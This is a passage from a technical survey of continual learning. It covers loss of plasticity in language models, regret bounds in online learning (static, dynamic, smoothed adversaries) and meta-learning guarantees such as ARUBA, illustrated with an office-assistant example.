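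Practice on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. For a model with P parameters, the fitted starting point is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where T counts stretches of five billion tokens. Doubling the size delays the decline by a factor of only 1.77. The table extends the formula to larger models.

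| Parameters | Predicted start of decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 314 million | 0.7 trillion tokens | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion tokens | 1,300 |
| 70 billion | 60 trillion tokens | 860 |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion tokens | 540 |

Three of the models were also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and they declined too. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to become worse than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. This fits Liu and Mou's finding that abrupt changes make the problem worse, but also shows that the problem can arise without them.

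The last row of the table describes a model more than 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, and the formula fits two of the eight models poorly. The formula also predicts when learning starts to slow, not when it stops, and the early changes amount to a percent or two. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier performance instead of with a fresh network, so a model past its turning point may still learn Vietnamese faster than a new one.

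Some evidence from larger models agrees with the formula. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. After the same kind of instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Models with seven billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. But the mechanism may be different, and closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn. Springer and colleagues found that after longer pretraining, a change of the same size in the weights did more damage to a model's existing abilities.

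With narrow training, the loss can appear much sooner. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed. Versions saved later in training adapted more slowly to mathematics, programming and general questions, but not to more PubMed text. The paper traces part of the slowdown to the readout, the final layer that turns internal features into word predictions. Error signals pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network, and training on PubMed weakened the signals from other subjects. Restoring the original readout recovered part of the lost speed, but also some of the model's original knowledge, so the test doesn't fully separate a lost ability to learn from forgetting.

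One simple remedy is stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the best setting was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. The usual default is 0.1. Some models had a worse pretraining loss than others but did better after fine-tuning, so a supplier that chooses its base model by pretraining loss alone could pick one that learns less well later. The experiments involved a single round of fine-tuning, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts under continual updates.

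### Agents that are replaced or learn through text

If the office assistant trains on four million tokens of the firm's text a day, it will get through about 1.5 billion in a year, less than a third of one language stretch in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment. Their formula predicts that this would have little effect on a large model. But the assistant will pass the 100 million tokens of Ren and colleagues' experiment in 25 days, and invoices and meeting requests are arguably as narrow as biomedical abstracts. A specialised agent is probably at more urgent risk from the narrowness of its work than from the total amount of training, although neither experiment used an agent's own stream of data.

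Regularly replacing a model limits the damage if each replacement starts from weights from before the damage occurred. A firm that builds every monthly version from the same base model, using its stored records, gives each version the same capacity to learn. The damage can accumulate if the firm builds each version from the previous one. The supplier's base model may also have lost some plasticity during pretraining.

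An assistant that learns only by writing notes keeps its weights fixed, so its work can't reduce their plasticity. It can record October's expense rules on the day they arrive. But it can't learn a skill that the fixed model can't pick up from text, however many notes it keeps. If the firm later trains the model on the notes, the risk of losing plasticity returns.

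## Regret: guarantees for a single changing stream

One of the questions about the assistant's year was how much harm it does while learning. Its total loss is hard to judge by itself, because some streams are harder than others. If the right answers were coin tosses, for example, every learner would err about half the time. Online learning theory therefore subtracts the loss of a comparator, a predictor that faces the same stream. If the learner uses weights w_t in round t, and ℓ_t is the loss function for that round, its regret over m rounds against the comparator u is

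R(u) = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u), summed over t = 1, …, m.

This is static regret, because u never changes. The usual comparator is the weights with the lowest total loss in hindsight. Average lifelong error has no comparator. The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than m, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

The obvious strategy of using whichever weights would have done best on all past rounds can fail. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) gives an example in which the learner chooses a single weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss is z_t · w, where z_t is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. The best weight for the past rounds is always the worst one for the next, so the learner loses 1 in every round after the first, while a comparator that stays at 0 loses nothing.

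### Online gradient descent

Online gradient descent changes its weights more cautiously. After each round it takes a step of size η against the gradient g_t of that round's loss:

w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − η g_t),

where Π moves the weights back to the nearest permitted point if the step took them outside the permitted region. Suppose that the losses and the region are convex, no two points in the region are more than D apart, and no gradient is longer than G.

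The proof follows the squared distance from the learner to u. Expanding the square gives

‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η g_t·(w_t − u) + η²G².

The projection can't break this inequality, because it never moves the weights further from a permitted point. Convexity means that g_t·(w_t − u) is at least ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u), so

ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ (‖w_t − u‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u‖²) / 2η + ηG²/2.

When these inequalities are added up over all rounds, every distance cancels except the first and the last, which leaves

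R(u) ≤ D²/2η + ηG²m/2.

The step size η = D/(G√m) minimises the right-hand side, and the bound becomes

R(u) ≤ DG√m.

With D = G = 1, the average regret is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Orabona proves that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. If m isn't known in advance, the learner can use the shrinking step size D/(G√t), for which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a bound of 1.5 DG√m.

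The proof assumes nothing about where the data comes from, because each inequality concerns a single loss that has already arrived. Whenever the learner does worse than u by more than ηG²/2, its next step brings it closer to u. It therefore can't keep doing much worse than u, even if an opponent picks each loss after seeing the learner's weights.

The proof needs convex losses, so it doesn't cover most neural networks, including the assistant's. Experiments are a poor substitute for a proof here, because a fixed dataset isn't chosen to make the learner fail. Orabona notes that Adam, the optimiser from the previous section, fails on particular sequences of losses.

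Regret can also miss the harm caused by an irreversible mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that the comparator faces the same inputs as the learner, even if the learner's earlier actions affected those inputs. A mistake that spoils later rounds for the learner therefore spoils them for the comparator too.

### When the best fixed answer is poor

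Suppose an assistant has to answer the same yes-or-no question 1,000 times, and the right answer switches every 100 rounds. Any fixed answer is wrong 500 times, so an assistant that always answers yes has no static regret. One that repeats the latest right answer is wrong only at the nine switches, and perhaps in the first round, so its static regret is about −490. A guarantee of low static regret doesn't distinguish between the two.

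Dynamic regret replaces u with a sequence of comparators u_1, …, u_m, one for each round:

R(u_1, …, u_m) = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t).

The difficulty of competing with such a sequence depends on its path length, the total distance that the comparator moves:

P = Σ ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖, summed over t = 2, …, m.

The earlier proof needs only one change. When the comparator moves, its squared distance from the learner can jump by at most 2D times the distance moved. Adding these jumps gives

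R(u_1, …, u_m) ≤ (D² + 2DP)/2η + ηG²m/2,

and the best step size for a known P reduces this to G√(m(D² + 2DP)).

In the example, let the assistant answer yes with probability p and its loss be its probability of being wrong. This loss is convex in p, with D = G = 1. A comparator that is always right moves nine times, so P = 9. The table shows the upper limits on the assistant's total loss implied by the two kinds of regret, and the actual loss of online gradient descent if it starts on the right answer.

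| Step size | Limit from static regret | Limit from dynamic regret | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032, best for static regret | 532 | 316 | 147 |
| 0.138, best for P = 9 | 573 | 138 | 37 |

The larger step weakens the static guarantee but cuts the actual loss by three quarters. Choosing it requires knowing how much the comparator will move. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) removes this requirement with an algorithm called Ader. It runs several copies of online gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and averages their predictions, giving more weight to copies with lower past losses. For 1,000 rounds, Orabona's version needs eight copies. In the example, it guarantees a total loss of at most 272 without needing to know the number of switches.

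Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret of a lower order than G√(m(D² + DP)). An algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear dynamic regret only against comparators whose path length grows more slowly than m. If the comparator moves a fixed distance every round, the guarantee grows in proportion to m and is too weak to be useful.

The bound holds for every comparator sequence, so the analyst can choose the most informative one afterwards. If 5% of the firm's records contain clerical errors, a comparator that reproduces every record has to move constantly, while one that ignores the errors suffers some loss but moves only when the rules change. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for considering only the comparator that is best in each round, because random noise can move that comparator even when the source never changes.

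Another option is a comparator that changes only at the boundaries between tasks. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) uses this idea in task-averaged regret, which the next section covers.

### Learning a rule for yes-or-no decisions

Real requests differ, so the assistant needs a rule that gives an answer for each input. Whether it can achieve sublinear regret against the best fixed rule in a class depends on the class.

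Suppose an invoice needs a manager's approval if its amount, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at least some unknown threshold θ. Each value of θ gives one possible rule. This class of rules has a VC dimension of 1 because its rules can label any single amount either way, but no threshold requires approval for the smaller of two amounts and not for the larger. Such a simple class is easy to learn if the invoices are independent draws from a fixed source.

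An opponent who chooses the invoices can make the assistant wrong every time, even though some approval limit fits all the answers so far. The opponent first presents an invoice for 0.5. If the assistant says that it needs approval, the opponent replies that it doesn't, so the limit must be above 0.5, and the next invoice is for 0.75. If the assistant says that it doesn't need approval, the opponent replies that it does, and the next invoice is for 0.25. Each round halves the range of possible limits without emptying it. Choosing answers at random doesn't help much, because the opponent can also choose the correct answers at random and make the assistant wrong half the time on average.

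The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on every deterministic learner while at least one rule in the class still fits all the answers. For thresholds on [0, 1], it is infinite. Plaut and colleagues cite the classical result that sublinear regret against an unrestricted opponent is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. If there are only n possible amounts, the dimension is log₂ n, according to *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021). For invoices of up to $10,000 in whole cents, that is about 20.

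Classes with infinite Littlestone dimension become learnable if the opponent has less control over the inputs. In the smoothed setting, the opponent chooses a distribution in each round, and the input is a random draw from it. The distribution 𝒟 must satisfy

𝒟(A) ≤ U(A)/σ for every set of inputs A,

where U is the uniform distribution and σ is a number between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.01, the opponent can concentrate the invoices on 1% of the range but no further. After ten halvings, the range of possible limits has a width of about 0.001, and the next invoice has at most a 10% chance of falling inside it. The opponent can still adapt each distribution to what has happened so far and choose the right answers freely.

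A finite VC dimension is then enough for sublinear regret. For a class of VC dimension d, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives an upper bound on expected regret of

√(m · d · log(m/σ)).

For thresholds, with m = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, this is about 370 mistakes, or 3.7% of the rounds. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* also proves a lower bound of order √(dm log(1/σd)) for some classes, so learning gets harder as the inputs become more concentrated.

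Smoothness is a plausible assumption for ordinary invoices, whose senders don't know what the assistant has learned, but much less plausible for a fraudster who chooses amounts to probe for the approval limit. Both results also concern static regret, so they don't guarantee that the assistant will keep up if the limit changes.

### Low regret with forgetting, and the reverse

Evron and colleagues warn against confusing regret with forgetting. In their linear model, each task is one round, and regret uses the learner's loss on a new task just before fitting it. Some weight vector w* solves every task, so the comparator's loss is zero. Regret then measures how badly the learner predicted each new task, while forgetting measures how badly the final weights do on the old ones.

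On the slowly turning stream from the section on forgetting, the learner has low regret and forgets almost everything. Its losses on new tasks add up to 0.027 over the 1,000 tasks, but its final weights have an average loss of 0.93 on those same tasks.

Conversely, regret can be high without any forgetting. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a single input along a different axis and a correct answer of 1. A learner that starts with all weights at zero predicts 0 on every new task, so its loss is 1 each time and its total regret is 100. Forgetting is zero because the inputs are at right angles to one another, so learning one task doesn't change the predictions on earlier ones.

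The second example needs a w* of length 10. The section on forgetting assumed that w* had a length of at most 1. Under that limit, total regret cannexceed 1 for any order of tasks, because each fit reduces the squared distance to w* by at least the learner's latest loss. Average regret in that model therefore always shrinks to zero, even on streams where forgetting is catastrophic.

### From regret to error on new data

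Regret measures performance on the data that arrived. If those data are independent draws from one source, online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into a bound on generalisation error.

Let F(w) be the expected loss of the weights w on a fresh example. The learner chooses w_t before it sees example t, so this example is a fair test of w_t, and the expected value of ℓ_t(w_t) is F(w_t). The same is true of the comparator. Dividing the regret by m therefore compares the average expected loss of the learner's successive versions with F(u). If F is convex, averaging the weights themselves gives a single model w̄ that does at least as well as the versions do on average:

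E[F(w̄)] ≤ F(u) + E[R(u)]/m.

Unlike the firm's December test, this approach uses every example for both testing and training. For losses between 0 and 1, Orabona also proves a bound on the average expected loss of the successive versions that holds with probability 1 − δ. This bound adds 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) to the right-hand side. With D = G = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the regret term is 0.01 and the added term is 0.054. So, with probability 0.95, the average expected loss of the versions is at most 0.064 higher than that of the best fixed weights.

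The conversion fails when the source changes, because example t is then a fair test only for the source at time t. The regret bound still holds, but it covers only past rounds. In the stream that switches every 100 rounds, an assistant that repeats the latest right answer makes at most ten mistakes in the first 1,000 rounds, but it is wrong in round 1,001 because the answer switches again.

If the requests within one task are independent, the firm can apply the conversion to that task alone, but then has fewer examples. After 400 requests involving April's new software, the two terms add up to 0.32. For a learner that satisfies the assumptions, this guarantees only that the average expected loss of its versions since the change is within 0.32 of the expected loss of the best fixed weights for the new software.

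## Guarantees for learning across a sequence of online tasks

The guarantee for April's software was weak partly because the calculation ignored what the assistant had learned since January. The bound for online gradient descent allows the starting weights to be as far as D from the best ones, where D is the width of the permitted region. If the firm's tasks have similar solutions, an assistant that has trained on several can start much closer to the best weights for the next, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the starting distance.

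### From a pool of tasks to a sequence

Jonathan Baxter formalised the statistical version of learning to learn in 2000. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) describes his setting as a distribution over tasks, each of which is itself a distribution over examples. The learner trains on examples from several randomly drawn tasks and is judged only on how well it then does on a new task from the same distribution, using few examples.

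In *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning*, Alquier, Mai and Pontil (2016) study a setting where tasks arrive one at a time, as do the examples within each task, and assume nothing about how either is generated. Their learner chooses among K representations, or ways of turning raw inputs into features. Before each task, it draws a representation at random, then learns the task with any online algorithm. Afterwards, it lowers the probability of each representation according to the loss it would have given on that task.

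The comparator uses the single best representation throughout, with the best predictor for each task. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the learner's expected average loss exceeds the comparator's by at most the regret per example within a task plus √(ln K / 2T), where K is the number of representations and T is the number of tasks. With 1,000 representations, the second term is 0.19 after 100 tasks and 0.06 after 1,000. The first term is typically of order 1/√m for m examples per task, and seeing more tasks doesn't reduce it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because after every task the learner must work out how all K representations would have performed.

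Finn and colleagues' *Online Meta-Learning* learns starting weights instead. Its example is a family of sine waves. A single model trained on all of them predicts roughly zero everywhere, which is a poor answer for any one wave, but well-chosen starting weights can adapt to a new wave after a few examples. Each task is one round. The learner picks starting weights φ_t, adapts them to some data from the task with a procedure U_t, and only then incurs the loss f_t. Its regret is

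Σ f_t(U_t(φ_t)) − min over φ of Σ f_t(U_t(φ)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Regret is measured against the best fixed starting weights, which may also adapt to each task. The algorithm, follow the meta leader, picks the starting weights that would have done best across all past tasks after adapting to each. Finn and colleagues prove that its regret grows only as log T if each loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. If the gradient step used to adapt is small enough, the loss after adaptation is also strongly convex, so a standard result for online learning applies.

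This regret leaves out the mistakes the learner makes while adapting, which matter a great deal for an assistant that pays bills as it learns. And, as Khodak and colleagues point out, matching the best starting point achieves little if even that one leads to high losses.

### Task-averaged regret

They propose comparing the learner with the best fixed weights for each task. Suppose there are T tasks of m rounds each, and the learner uses weights w_{t,i} in round i of task t. Its task-averaged regret is

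R̄ = (1/T) Σ_t [ Σ_i ℓ_{t,i}(w_{t,i}) − min over w of Σ_i ℓ_{t,i}(w) ].

The comparator stays fixed within a task and may change completely at the next one. Every round counts, including the first.

Task-averaged regret does not always shrink to zero as the learner meets more tasks. Suppose that a coin toss decides each month whether the firm reimburses taxi fares, and nobody tells the assistant the result. The assistant has an even chance of getting the month's first claim wrong, while the best fixed answer for that month is never wrong. The expected task-averaged regret is therefore at least 0.5, however many months pass. The assistant can learn from past months that the outcome of one claim reveals the rule for the whole month, but it cannot learn to predict that rule before the first claim.

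A useful guarantee is therefore one that grows more slowly than m within each task and gets smaller when the tasks are alike.

### The ARUBA framework

Average Regret-Upper-Bound Analysis, or ARUBA, is a general way to obtain such guarantees. Khodak and colleagues introduced it in their second paper of 2019, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*. It starts from the regret bound for one task. If online gradient descent starts task t at φ with step size η, the losses are convex and no gradient is longer than G, its regret on the task is at most

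U_t(φ, η) = ‖w*_t − φ‖² / 2η + ηG²m,

where w*_t is the task's best fixed weight vector. (The second term is twice as large as in the previous section, which changes only the constants.) The learner controls φ and η, and the task matters only through w*_t.

Averaging over the tasks gives

R̄ ≤ (1/2η) · (1/T) Σ ‖w*_t − φ‖² + ηG²m.

The best fixed φ in hindsight is the mean of the w*_t. Let V² be their mean squared distance from it, so that V measures the spread of the solutions. The right-hand side becomes V²/2η + ηG²m, which is smallest at η = V/(G√(2m)), where it equals

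GV√(2m).

If the learner starts each task from scratch, D replaces V in the bound. With G = 1, m = 100, D = 10 and V = 1, the bound is about 141 per task when starting from scratch and about 14 when starting from the mean.

The learner knows neither the mean nor V in advance. But after each task it can compute w*_t, which gives it the whole function U_t. Choosing φ and η for the next task is therefore an online learning problem with one round per task and U_t as the loss. Any algorithm with sublinear regret on these losses will, on average, approach the bound for the best fixed φ and η.

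Using the average of all the w*_t so far as the starting point is enough. The total squared distance then exceeds that of the best fixed start by exactly Σ ‖w*_t − φ_t‖²/t, which is at most D²(1 + ln T). The average excess per task therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/T.

The table shows this calculation for the example, assuming that the solutions scatter independently around a common centre with V = 1 and that the learner knows V. The learner uses a large step on the first task, where the bound is 141, and the best step for V = 1 on every later task.

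| Tasks so far | Expected average bound per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 141 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 |

If V is unknown, the learner must also learn the step size, which is harder because U_t grows without limit as η approaches zero. Khodak and colleagues solve this with a second online algorithm that works on the step size alone. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the full guarantee is

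R̄ ≤ (V + min{(1 + 1/V)/√T, 1/T^(1/4)}) · √m.

The second part vanishes as tasks accumulate. What remains is of order GV√m.

Transfer therefore reduces the constant in the bound but doesn't change how the bound grows with m. It helps most on short tasks, lowering the average bound per round from 1.41 to 0.14 when a task lasts 100 rounds, but only from 0.14 to 0.014 when the task lasts 10,000 rounds. By then, a learner starting from scratch is also doing well.

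### How much better could a learner do?

A much simpler rule, starting each task at the best weights of the previous one, gives nearly the same guarantee. The expected squared distance is 2V², because both solutions scatter around the centre, and the bound is about 20, compared with 14 for the mean. In their first paper, Khodak and colleagues call this rule a "strawman" but concede that it is worse by only a constant factor. They tested both rules on 812 small text-classification tasks, in which the learner had to identify which of four Wikipedia pages a sentence came from. Averaging did much better on the tasks with the fewest examples. The solutions were fairly similar across tasks. With 32 examples per class, they all fitted inside a region of radius 0.32, while the permitted region had a radius of 1.

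The same paper proves that no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions. If there are at least three weights and all the solutions lie in a ball of diameter D*, an opponent can force a task-averaged regret of at least

GD*√m / 4.

In the example, the solutions all lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, so they fit in a ball of diameter 2 and the lower bound is 5. The best possible guarantee is therefore between 5 and 14, and even a million earlier tasks would not bring it below 5.

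### When the centre moves

A fixed starting point works well when all tasks resemble one typical task. Suppose instead that 500 tasks scatter around one centre with V = 1, and the next 500 scatter with the same spread around another centre 8 units away. The mean of all the solutions lies halfway between the two centres and is not close to any solution. The spread around that mean is √17, or about 4.1, so the best fixed starting point gives a bound of 58.

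ARUBA handles this case by using dynamic regret for the starting point. The learner competes with a moving sequence of reference points ψ_1, …, ψ_T, and the guarantee depends on the spread V_ψ of the solutions around these points and on their path length P. Learning the starting point now costs, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

min{(1 + P)/(V_ψ T), √((1 + P)/T)} · √m.

In the example, the reference points move once, so P = 8, and this term is small after 1,000 tasks. The learner updates its starting point by gradient descent with a fixed step. With the step size that Khodak and colleagues use, each update sets the starting point to the previous task's best weights, which makes the strawman a sound rule for a changing world. With a suitable step size within tasks, its expected bound averages about 20 over the 1,000 tasks, including a bound of 340 on the first task after the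 move.

The advantage depends on the centre moving rarely. If the tasks alternated between the two centres, the previous task's weights would always be a bad starting point. Starting from them would give a bound of about 115, and a fixed start halfway between the centres would again do better, at 58.

### Unusual tasks

When tasks have nothing in common, V is as large as the distances a learner starting from scratch would face, and the gain disappears. Tasks with distant solutions may still share something else, such as useful features. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) contrasts learning such shared structure with learning a starting point, which requires the solutions to be close together.

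*Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) studies a learner that has to learn the features its tasks share. The learner sees only the result of the action it chose, and the solutions to all the tasks lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. The paper's guarantee is better than the one for learning each task separately if each task lasts much longer than d² rounds and the number of tasks is much larger than k times the square root of the number of rounds per task. With d = 20, k = 2 and 40,000 rounds per task, this improvement requires far more than 400 tasks.

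An experienced learner can do worse than a new one on a single unusual task. Suppose the learner has trained on many tasks with V = 1 and has settled on the best step size for them, 0.071. Its next task has one weight, which starts 10 units from its best value, and the loss in each round is the remaining distance. After 100 rounds the weight has moved only 7 units, and the regret is 650. A new learner would use a step size of 0.71, reach the best value within 15 rounds and have a regret of 106. The small steps that kept regret low on the familiar tasks slow the learner's adaptation to a different one.

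Task-averaged regret can hide such a failure. If 999 tasks have a regret of 10 and one has a regret of 10,000, the average is about 20, which looks excellent. The assumptions do limit any one task's regret to GDm, or 1,000 in the running example. But G has to cover the steepest loss the learner could meet. If one of the firm's tasks involves payments large enough to ruin it, either G is enormous and the guarantee is weak, or the analysis has left that task out. Good results on the other 999 tasks also can't undo permanent harm.

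### Losses that jump

The derivation so far requires convex losses. *Learning-to-Learn Non-Convex Piecewise-Lipschitz Functions* (Balcan, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) extends it to losses that may be non-convex and may jump. The main application is tuning the settings of other algorithms. For example, an algorithm might pack a bag of limited capacity by picking items in decreasing order of value divided by weight^ρ, where ρ is the setting to tune. Suppose the capacity is 2, two items each have value 0.99 and weight 1, and a third has value and weight 1.01. Setting ρ = 1 packs only the third item, for a total value of 1.01, while ρ = 3 packs the other two, for 1.98. The total jumps when ρ passes a point just above 2.

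As with the approval limits in the previous section, low regret is impossible if an opponent can place such jumps anywhere. Balcan and colleagues therefore assume the jumps are dispersed. Roughly, for every ε down to m^(−β), at most about εm of the m losses may jump between any two points a distance ε apart. A larger β means the jumps are more spread out.

The learner starts each task with a probability distribution over settings instead of a single point. Its regret on a task is at most

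λm + ln(1/Z)/λ + a term of order m^(1−β),

where λ is the step size and Z is the probability that the starting distribution gives to a small ball around the task's best setting. Earlier tasks help the learner to put more probability in the right place. With one setting between 0 and 1, 100 rounds and β = 1/2, a uniform start gives Z = 0.2 for a typical task, and the first two terms add up to 25 at the best step size. If every task has the same best setting, they can approach zero.

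The last term comes from the jumps, and experience with other tasks cannot reduce it. Balcan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. When β = 1/2, this term is of order √m, the same order as the part that transfer improves. Learning the starting distribution also becomes exponentially harder as the number of settings grows, so the method suits an algorithm with one or two settings but not a network with millions of weights.

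### Seeing only the chosen action

ARUBA also assumes that the learner can work out the loss it would have had from every other choice. An assistant that forwards a request to one of 1,000 employees finds out only whether that employee could deal with it. This is called bandit feedback. *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandit Algorithms* (Khodak, Osadchiy and colleagues, 2023) proves the first guarantees for sequences of tasks with bandit feedback when an opponent sets the losses.

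With d actions, the best possible regret on a single task is of order √(dm). If only s actions are ever the best for a task, and the best action is always clearly better than the runner-up, task-averaged regret approaches the order of √(sm ln d). With 1,000 employees to choose from, 10,000 requests per task, and a best employee who is always one of the same five, the two bounds are about 3,200 and 590, ignoring constants. The learner doesn't need to know s. If every employee is the best choice equally often, the guarantee returns to the single-task rate.

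However, the learner must know when each task begins. Some algorithms can handle unannounced task switches, but Khodak, Osadchiy and colleagues note that the guarantees for these algorithms can't improve on treating each task separately.

### Unknown boundaries

In April the assistant would probably detect the new software from a jump in its error rate. *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar signal. Its algorithm tests the current model on each new batch of data. If the loss is above a threshold, the algorithm treats the batch as the start of a new task and goes back to the shared starting point. Otherwise it continues from the current model.

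The bound on expected task-averaged regret has one part that shrinks as tasks become more alike and another that grows, because similar tasks are harder to tell apart. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the average loss is at least Δ higher on a new task than on the current one. Limiting detection errors over R rounds then requires more than (4/Δ²) ln R examples per batch. For 10,000 rounds, this is about 230 examples when Δ is 0.4 and about 3,700 when Δ is 0.1.

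The proof allows non-convex losses, but it assumes that each task has weights that solve it perfectly and that every update reduces the model's distance to them by at least a fixed proportion. It also assumes that the loss rises noticeably whenever the task changes. The slowly turning stream in the section on forgetting violates this last assumption, so a threshold would never detect a change there.

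### Forgetting how to start

In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Continual Meta-Learning* (2023), Chen, Shui and colleagues distinguished two kinds of forgetting. In the first, the model gets worse at an old task when it adapts to a new one, but a good starting point lets it recover with a few examples. In the second, the starting point itself changes to suit a new environment, and the model can lose this ability to recover quickly.

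They divide the stream into N environments of M tasks each. Every task comes with a batch of m examples, and the learner is judged on fresh data from that task. After K gradient steps per task, its average excess error over each task's best model is at most of the order of

(V̄ + 1/√M + √P/(M√N)) · √(1/K + 1/m).

Here V̄ is the average spread of solutions within an environment, 1/√M is the error from learning where to start in each one, and the term with the path length P is the error from moving between them. If every move covers a similar distance, P grows in proportion to N, so the number of environments cancels out, but how long each one lasts still matters. With 100 tasks per environment, the error from learning where to start is a tenth of what it is with one. Chen, Shui and colleagues conclude that a small average error is impossible when environments differ greatly and change often.

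Their algorithm changes the starting point a lot when it detects a new environment and less after that. They tested it on a model trained to classify handwritten characters and then given a mixture of more characters, digits and pictures of clothing. The table compares it with MAML, a standard method that kept its original starting point throughout this test.

| Environment | Fixed starting point | Adjusted starting point |
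|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (familiar) | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Digits (new) | 75.4% | 86.8% |
| Clothing (new) | 61.0% | 66.7% |

The adjusted learner lost about two points on familiar tasks and gained about eleven and six points on new ones. Like average lifelong error, the theoretical measure doesn't penalise forgetting an environment that never returns.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly applied the same approach to new kinds of problem. *Meta-LinEXP3* (Li, Xu and Xie, 2026) studies tasks in which the available actions change every round, as when a shop recommends products from a changing stock. The loss of an action is the inner product of its features and a hidden vector. The paper measures the similarity of tasks by the angle between their hidden vectors rather than the distance, because doubling a vector changes all the losses but not which action is best.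 The method ignores past tasks whose vectors point the opposite way, because learning from them would be harmful. If the learner knows the distribution of the features, its regret on a task of n rounds is of order √n. If it doesn't, the leading term is of order n^(2/3). Without predictable structure across the tasks, total regret can still grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

*Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) adapts task-averaged regret to a sender who repeatedly chooses what information to reveal to influence someone's decision. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) does something similar for reinforcement learning agents that restore power after a blackout. In its theorem, the penalty for learning across M tasks falls as log M / M, but only if the learner is given the best policy for every past task and knows in advance how similar the tasks are.

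Papers still use different comparators to measure regret. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) compares its agent with one that knows the true distribution of tasks but must still learn each task. Low regret by this measure means that the agent performs nearly as well as one that starts with this knowledge, which is a weaker guarantee than performing nearly as well as the best policy.

### What deep networks break

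The ARUBA argument relies on convexity to guarantee that gradient descent approaches a task's best weights from any starting point, that the learner can find those weights afterwards, and that starting closer to them gives a better bound. None of this is guaranteed for a deep network, whose loss on a task may have many minima of different quality.

The least obvious problem is measuring distance between weights. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes its weights but not its predictions. Two networks can therefore solve the same task in the same way with weights that are far apart, and the average of those weights may not solve the task. V would then overstate how different the tasks are, and the mean would be a poor starting point. Training on every task from the same initial weights may avoid this in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

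The argument also assumes that the learner can learn as well on the thousandth task as on the first. This is true for online gradient descent on convex losses, because the bound for a task depends only on the learner's starting point and step sizes. But the networks in the section on plasticity, which started each task from the weights left by the previous one, much as the strawman does, became steadily worse at learning.

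Methods based on the theory can bring modest gains on neural networks. Khodak and colleagues used ARUBA to give each weight its own step size, with larger steps for weights that had changed more in earlier tasks. They applied this to Reptile, a popular method that repeatedly moves the starting point towards each task's trained weights. On Mini-ImageNet, with five classes and one example of each, accuracy rose from 49.97% with standard Reptile to 50.73%. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it fell from 89.4% to 86.7%. The learned step sizes were small in the early layers, which extract general features, and larger in the later ones, so they reflected which parts of the network the tasks shared, without this being specified in advance.

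### A task that has not arrived yet

The regret bounds in this section, like those for a single stream, cover only data the learner has already seen. A guarantee about the next task requires Baxter's assumption that past and future tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, and the examples within each task must also be drawn independently.

Online-to-batch conversion then works at both levels. The learner takes the starting point and step size it had before a randomly chosen past task, runs on m examples of the new task and averages the weights it passes through. For convex losses between 0 and 1, Khodak and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ its expected loss exceeds that of the best weights for the new task by at most

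R̄/m + √(8 ln(1/δ)/T).

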